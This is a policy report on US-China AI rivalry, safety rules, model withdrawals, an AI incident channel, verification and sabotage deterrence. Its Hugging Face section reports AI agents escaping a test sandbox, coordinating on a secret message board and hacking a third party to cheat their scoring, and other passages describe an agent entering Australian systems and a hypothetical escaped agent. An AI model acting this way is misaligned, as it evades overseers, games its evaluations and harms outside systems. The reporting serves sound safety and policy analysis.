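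### Is China racing for the same thing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race to AGI between the US and China began as an American fiction. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) appears to quote at length, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but that the people describing this one are mostly Westerners, many of whom profit from it. He thinks the real race is between American companies, and he fears that talk of a race with China could start one by prompting China to respond.

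China's published plans emphasise using AI across the economy more than developing AGI. The government's main AI strategy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, calls for AI agents and similar products to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed whole economies over decades and gave no country a permanent advantage.

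Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Xi Jinping made a similar point at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. He also warned that the technology brought unprecedented risks.

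Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should "attach importance to" developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the usual Chinese translation of AGI. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the Politburo may have meant something like a large language model. Company leaders have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

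Transformer replies that Chinese companies spend far less on this goal. It compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. That comparison leaves out Alibaba, which in February 2025 promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The article's author also co-wrote a related paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources.

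William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET object on different grounds, arguing that China is pursuing AGI by routes other than larger language models, such as robots that learn from the physical world and systems modelled on the brain. Zhu Songchun, who heads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. If Hannas and Chang are right, American analysts who look for giant data centres could miss much of China's effort.

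A shortage of chips may also help explain why China has no huge AI project. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, which include factories and plenty of specialised data. A country with few advanced chips would choose that strategy whether or not its leaders wanted superintelligence. China's use of a large new supply of chips would be a better test of its leaders' aims. If the government gathered the chips in one or two laboratories, Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would be much weaker. So far the government has not tried to centralise the country's computing power.

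Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for an American race to superintelligence, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI later. He never claimed that China was already fully committed, so its present plans can't refute his prediction. But the prediction is a weak reason to give up a precaution today, particularly if American racing would itself wake the Party up. *Against racing to AGI* takes a middle position. It argues that the rhetoric has moved towards a race but expresses doubt that one has begun.

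In military AI, however, China does want the same things as the United States. PLA writers openly describe "intelligentization", the integration of AI into warfare, as a contest, and the PLA is asking for counterparts to American systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about AGI has little bearing on whether the two militaries are hurrying to deploy targeting software.

### Chinese safety rules and testing

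China has stricter rules than the United States on releasing a chatbot to the public. Since August 2023, companies whose AI services can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a technical standard, they should test the model with at least 2,000 questions and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

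These rules mainly govern what a model outputs. They cover politics, discrimination and privacy much more thoroughly than hacking or loss of control, and they exempt research and systems that the public in China doesn't use. So they offer little protection against an unsafe military system or against misuse by a foreigner who downloads a model's weights. A government framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI, but it is only guidance.

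China softened its AI rules once, in 2023, but it is unclear whether competition with the US was a reason. The April draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version, three months later, asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Officials said they wanted to balance development and security. They did not attribute the change to American competition, and the original requirement may simply have been unworkable.

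Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to superintelligence, gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D for safety and Alibaba a D-minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C-plus. Meta and xAI also got a D, so poor disclosure is not unique to China. DeepSeek described its safety tests in more detail in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published eight months after the model's release.

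Publishing model weights is probably the riskiest thing Chinese developers routinely do, but they have strong commercial reasons for it. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 at first, despite competition from American companies. There is no public case of a Chinese developer or official dropping a test and citing the United States as the reason. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence of caution than it would be in America, where lawsuits, leaks and a free press make these decisions easier to find.

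Chinese companies nearly caught up with American ones while having to register their models with the government before release. This counts against David Sacks's argument that the United States can't risk requiring approval for AI models because China won't wait. His best reply would be that registration checks political content and takes less time than serious testing for hacking ability. We would need to know how long registration delays Chinese models to settle this, but the Chinese government doesn't publish that.

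### When the US government slowed releases

Fear of China does not always lead to haste, as the US government has also delayed American models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the testing order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

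Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted customers at first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. David Sacks also objected, saying that the country would deviate from its strategy of winning through innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The administration went ahead despite these objections.

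It is unclear whether safety motivated the withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon had apparently told officials about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The government had no formal test or published threshold to apply, and it already had a bad relationship with Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that export law did not fit the purpose well. The government also acted only after the models were on sale, when some of the harm could already have happened.

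Rivalry with China may even have encouraged the delay, since it gives officials a reason to hold back any model they fear foreign hackers will use. It can therefore lead a government to speed up its military's use of AI while slowing public releases. That suits a country that wants strong AI without sharing it, and would explain why the administration chose export controls.

The White House has since made oversight more regular, though still voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished a testing framework in August but declined to publish it. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a way to work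 with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies accepted these new precautions while Chinese models were only a few months behind. How much the precautions reduce risk will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

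### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. If competition with China makes AI riskier, one would expect it to cause accidents like this.

OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had secretly built. The agents used flaws in a shared software store to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the models' habit of cheating for reward, their persistence on impossible tasks and their willingness to adopt each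 other's goals.

An independent investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded the software store, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' reasoning but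 was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The safeguards were inadequate, but no public evidence links this to competition with China. OpenAI's summary does not name competition as a cause. The model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a launch deadline is an unlikely explanation. The accident also happened during a test that OpenAI was running to decide what safeguards its models needed.

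Pressure to keep research moving could still have played a part. Restarting the tests within three days of a serious breach looks hasty, although the staff may have believed they had fixed the problem. OpenAI has good reason not to mention such pressure, particularly since California sued it in November over inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. METR and Redwood could not look into it because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards from their investigation. Internal messages about deadlines would be much better evidence, and the lawsuit might reveal some. They would support a link to China only if they mentioned Chinese competitors, not just Anthropic or Google.

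OpenAI has shown that a leading company can slow down despite competition. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring now adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to a pause once a model's hacking ability reached the "critical" level. Two weeks is a small part of a lead of several months, so the pause does not show what OpenAI would do if caution meant falling behind.

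### Which explanation fits best?

David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen think that losing to China is a greater danger than deploying AI too early. Their best argument is that Chinese developers are only months behind and give away models with weak safeguards, so an American delay might only briefly postpone the spread of a dangerous ability. A delay could also leave other countries depending on Chinese systems. But they have to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have borne the burden of the May testing order, both supported it, and show that a short wait before release would slow research enough for the US to lose its lead.

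Many people inside the laboratories worry more about the race itself. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said he hopes the industry slows down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

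These people know the pressure first-hand, and Trump's decision in May is an example of what Zhao fears. But the June withdrawals, the accord and OpenAI's own pause are hard to reconcile with their view, because all three happened when the race was at its closest. Altman said OpenAI helped write the letter, and a company that wants to slow down without losing customers would benefit if the government slowed its competitors too.

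Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race is between American companies fits the companies' behaviour best. It explains their shorter tests, the clauses about competitors in their safety policies and their rush to earn back the cost of a model. It fits the government's behaviour less well, since Trump and Hegseth had no product to sell but still gave the race with China as their reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh could answer that a false story about a race with China can still cause harm if leaders believe it. Samm Sacks heard an example at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, where a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's plan had made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

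Competition among American companies and competition with China probably reinforce each other. American companies hurry mainly because of each other, and a common rule could relieve that pressure by making them all wait. Opponents of such rules have repeatedly cited competition with China, and in May 2026 that argument helped to delay one. China may therefore have made American AI riskier chiefly by giving the US government a reason not to restrain its own companies. But Congress had not passed a broad privacy law or strict rules for social media before Chinese AI became a concern, so some of the missing AI rules would probably be missing anyway.

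## What can the United States and China agree on while they compete?

The two governments can most easily agree on steps that protect both without slowing either down. They have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not agreed on binding limits on military AI or on the development of more powerful models, and neither could yet reliably check whether the other was complying with such limits.

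### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US limits on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Lima that November, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022, which also covered the steps that inform such a decision. An early-warning system used to alert a president to incoming missiles would fall under the 2022 pledge but arguably not under the Lima statement. Both leaders gave up little by agreeing to the Lima statement, since neither country is known to want a computer to launch its missiles.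 The statement doesn't define "control" or provide any way to check compliance.

Contact resumed in 2026. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, lists the subjects officials were considering: unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open models. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Pete Hegseth became the first US defence secretary to accompany a president to China, but he does not appear to have met his Chinese counterpart separately, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*.

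The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported beforehand that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Economic officials are a reasonable choice for discussing companies' models, but they don't command any forces, so they can't promise much about targeting software or drones.

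### The September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. The main passage on AI is three sentences long in both. In the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange would take place "in November 2026". In the American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the term used throughout is "Super Intelligence (SI)".

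"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he made it official with an order on 29 September (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Researchers usually use the word for AI far more capable than people, so readers could easily think the American text is about machines that don't exist yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation" (*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean all AI, but it would matter if one of them later argued that an accident with an ordinary hacking agent was too minor to be an "SI incident".

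China's account adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This memorandum is separate from the AI channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quoted a Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

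Xi and Trump described the purpose of the talks differently. Xi told Trump that the two countries should not guard against each other and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI while keeping it under human control, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026). Trump agreed that they should keep talking. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

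### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no public record of a separate session of the dialogue that month. In October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the question to another department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). By 17 November neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese publication Caixin still described the session as planned for November. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the summit may have replaced the session.

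The summit's results on AI are known mostly from brief accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. It did not list the guardrails. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

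If Bessent's account is right, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an agreed text. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each strike to setting the rules in advance, so both militaries could say they already comply.

### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has said publicly which events it must report, who would answer a message or what should happen after that. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording leaves out a common kind of case, such as criminals in a third country using a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital. It is unclear whether Beijing would then have anything to report, or would even know about the attack.

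The most detailed Chinese account is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"), published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations for China told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article itself proposed that they first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. Bessent's published remarks do not mention consequences for failing to report. He expected to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them, but China's short official summary mentions neither subject.

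In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The criteria are hard to define because a low threshold will fill the channel with minor bugs, while a high one may leave officials arguing through the first hours of an accident about whether it qualifies.

### An escaped agent

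AI agents have already broken into other countries' systems by accident. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, could accept fairly easily that this was an accident, but China would have more reason to suspect a cover story after a similar intrusion.

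Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking ability, and the agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese cloud provider that also stores a provincial government's records. A useful first message from Washington would have to tell Beijing:

1. that the attack comes from a company's AI agent and that no government agency ordered it
2. when it started and which internet addresses it is coming from
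3. whether the company has stopped the agent, and how Chinese engineers can recognise any copies that are still running
4. whom to contact and when to expect the next message.

Beijing would need to reply by saying which systems were affected and whether the attack was still going on. Ideally, it would also promise not to retaliate while both sides investigated.

Each answer would reveal sensitive information. If the agent used an unpatched software flaw, describing the flaw would help Chinese engineers block the attack but could also help China's state hackers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The message might also reveal how capable an unreleased model is and expose the company to lawsuits. China would worry about showing which of its systems were weak and how long it took to notice the intrusion.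 If American spies had discovered the break-in because they were already inside the same network, a warning might expose them.

Washington also couldn't prove that the attack was an accident, since an intelligence agency could blame an escaped AI agent for a deliberate operation. The agent's logs would be the best evidence. If they showed it searching for the answers to its test, for instance, that would suggest an accident, because an agent sent to spy would have little reason to do so. But sharing the logs could reveal how the model works, and Chinese officials might suspect that someone had edited them.

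A government can only warn another government about accidents it knows of. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff missed several early signs, so no government channel could have carried a warning at that stage. For a channel between the United States and China to be effective, both countries would need rules that make companies report accidents quickly to their own governments.

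### Lessons from older hotlines

People often compare the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after some messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken half a day to send, decode and translate. The hotline was a teletype link rather than a telephone, because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give leaders time to think. During the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, President Johnson used it to explain American ship and aircraft movements to the Soviets.

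The hotline had almost no rules about when to use it until 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Agreeing on what to report took them eight years, even though a nuclear explosion is much easier to define than an AI accident. The AI channel could also start before its definitions are agreed, but AI is changing faster than missiles did.

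China's record with such links is poor. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the existing hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times the US had used it. China cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November, but in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

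Chinese officials say they are reluctant to use crisis channels because they think the channels make the US more willing to send ships and aircraft close to China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese officers also can't say much without their superiors' approval, which may take longer to get in a crisis. China has more reason to answer a call about an escaped AI agent, because neither side wants it loose. The channel's connection to the trade talks may also help while both leaders want the talks to succeed, but a new trade war could close the channel when relations are at their worst.

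A closer precedent is the 2015 hacking agreement between Xi and President Obama. They promised that neither government would steal companies' secrets for commercial gain, and set up a hotline for problems with cybercrime investigations. The security company FireEye found a large fall in Chinese break-ins by 2016, though the fall had begun before the agreement. In 2018 US prosecutors accused hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security of stealing such secrets again. The precedent suggests that an agreement may restrain China, particularly when the US can detect violations and threatens sanctions, but the effect may not last.

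### Rules for military AI

International efforts to write rules for military AI have lost support since 2023. That year the US and China both supported a general "call to action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the US endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, but neither the US nor China signed it. None of these texts was legally binding, so the US refusal in Spain showed that it had become less willing to support even voluntary principles.

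For more than a decade, the United Nations has hosted talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In late 2025 more than 150 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for progress towards an agreement. The US voted against it, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2023, and China abstained. The main negotiating group works by consensus, so either country can block a treaty there.

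The United States holds that the existing laws of war are enough. China says it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it listed five features: the weapon must be lethal, act with no human involvement throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and keep learning in ways that exceed people's expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a drone that hunts people by itself would be acceptable as long as people could stop it. Both countries' positions therefore leave them free to build most of what their militaries want.

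A narrower rule might have a better chance. The two countries could extend the Lima statement to early-warning systems, or agree to keep uncrewed ships and aircraft a minimum distance from each other's crews. Each side could see whether the other's drones kept their distance, which is much easier than finding out how much of the steering was automatic.

### How could either side check?

Limits on the largest training runs would be the easiest to verify, because they need huge data centres. Researchers have suggested several methods, some of which already work:

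- Satellite pictures can show roughly how many chips a site could hold, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre, but not what the chips are doing.
- Software can check where a chip is by measuring how fast it answers a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through a fibre-optic cable in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within ten thousandths must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Early versions of this exist.
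- Inspectors could visit data centres and compare the chips with a declared list. No new technology is required, but neither government has offered such access.
- Chips could keep records that let inspectors reconstruct what they were used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would have to show inspectors how the training produced them. This is still at the research stage.

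Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 5 per cent of the chips at a declared site for a forbidden training run, a check of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But random checks can't find a data centre that nobody declared, so inspectors would also need satellites, sales records and informants.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that countries could eventually combine six fairly independent methods to verify an agreement, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined cheat. Politics is another obstacle, because a location check that Washington regards as verification may look like spying to Beijing. In July 2025 China's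 internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Safety tests before release would be easier to start with. The two governments could agree on a method, test their own companies' models and exchange results. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests sharing non-sensitive technical information first, though he warns that distrust could hold back even this. Each side would have to trust the other's results for closed models, but it could check results for open-weight models by downloading them and repeating the tests. China's most widely used models are open-weight, so Americans could check them more easily than China could check the most widely used American ones. Abiri also thinks the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

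Military AI is the hardest to check. An inspector could not be sure a drone's software would stay the same after the visit. A headquarters can run a language model on a single server. Data-centre inspections would miss most of the uses the PLA has described in its requests for proposals.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If the two countries can't verify an agreement, they might restrain each other with threats, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. A country that expects sabotage has little reason to try. They call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction"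 (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence, and think it already exists to some extent.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then secretly damage its software or training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to state these steps clearly, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

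Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of view. A government might strike too early, at an ordinary project, or too late. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, since developers keep backup copies of their models and could continue elsewhere. And bombing a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed country, so the threat might not be believable until the danger was extreme.

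Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need a perfectly clear line, and that nuclear powers have lived with ambiguous ones. They suggest watching for AI that does AI research without people, because they think this would be the most dangerous step and hard to hide. They also say critics should compare the plan with the realistic alternatives, which they see as an unrestrained race or a treaty nobody can check.

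That reply answers the objection about timing better than the one about backups. If AI research speeds up greatly once machines do it, a delay of a few weeks may do little to help the country that is behind. Sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. A secret attack on a training run would look like a malfunction, so a government that carried one out would have to lie when its rival asked for an explanation. After that, neither side would have much reason to believe the other's reports of accidents.

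The proposal and an agreement partly overlap, though. Governments that wanted to avoid an attack on their data centres would have a reason to show the other side that they were not building anything threatening, and that would require some of the same inspections as a treaty.

### Would talks do harm?

Sceptics fear that the US will hold back useful measures to keep the talks going, and there is some evidence for this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Trump administration had frozen new limits on technology exports to China to protect trade negotiations. China's complaints in Geneva also suggest that it hopes to use safety talks to loosen the chip controls. The AI dialogue is part of the same trade process, which makes such a bargain easier.

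In November 2026, the US tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reported. This shows that Washington could hold talks and tighten export controls at the same time, although one case doesn't show that talks never delay them.

The more serious objection is probably that an agreement could give false comfort. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections, and the scale of the programme only became clear after scientists defected to the West. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions could fail in the same way, and a government that trusted the promise might spend less on defending itself against automated attacks.

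Supporters of talks can accept that lesson and still want an incident channel. A government can receive a warning without giving up a weapon or trusting the other side's intentions, and its engineers can check part of the warning within minutes by looking for the addresses it lists. The main risk is that an opponent might send a false report, but governments already deal with false denials. Promises about what either military will do with AI deserve much more suspicion, at least until there is a way to check them.

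The United States and China could test the channel inexpensively by running a joint exercise with an invented accident. If nobody in Beijing or Washington answered, or if the two sides couldn't agree on whether the accident was serious enough to report, they would find out before a real AI agent escaped.
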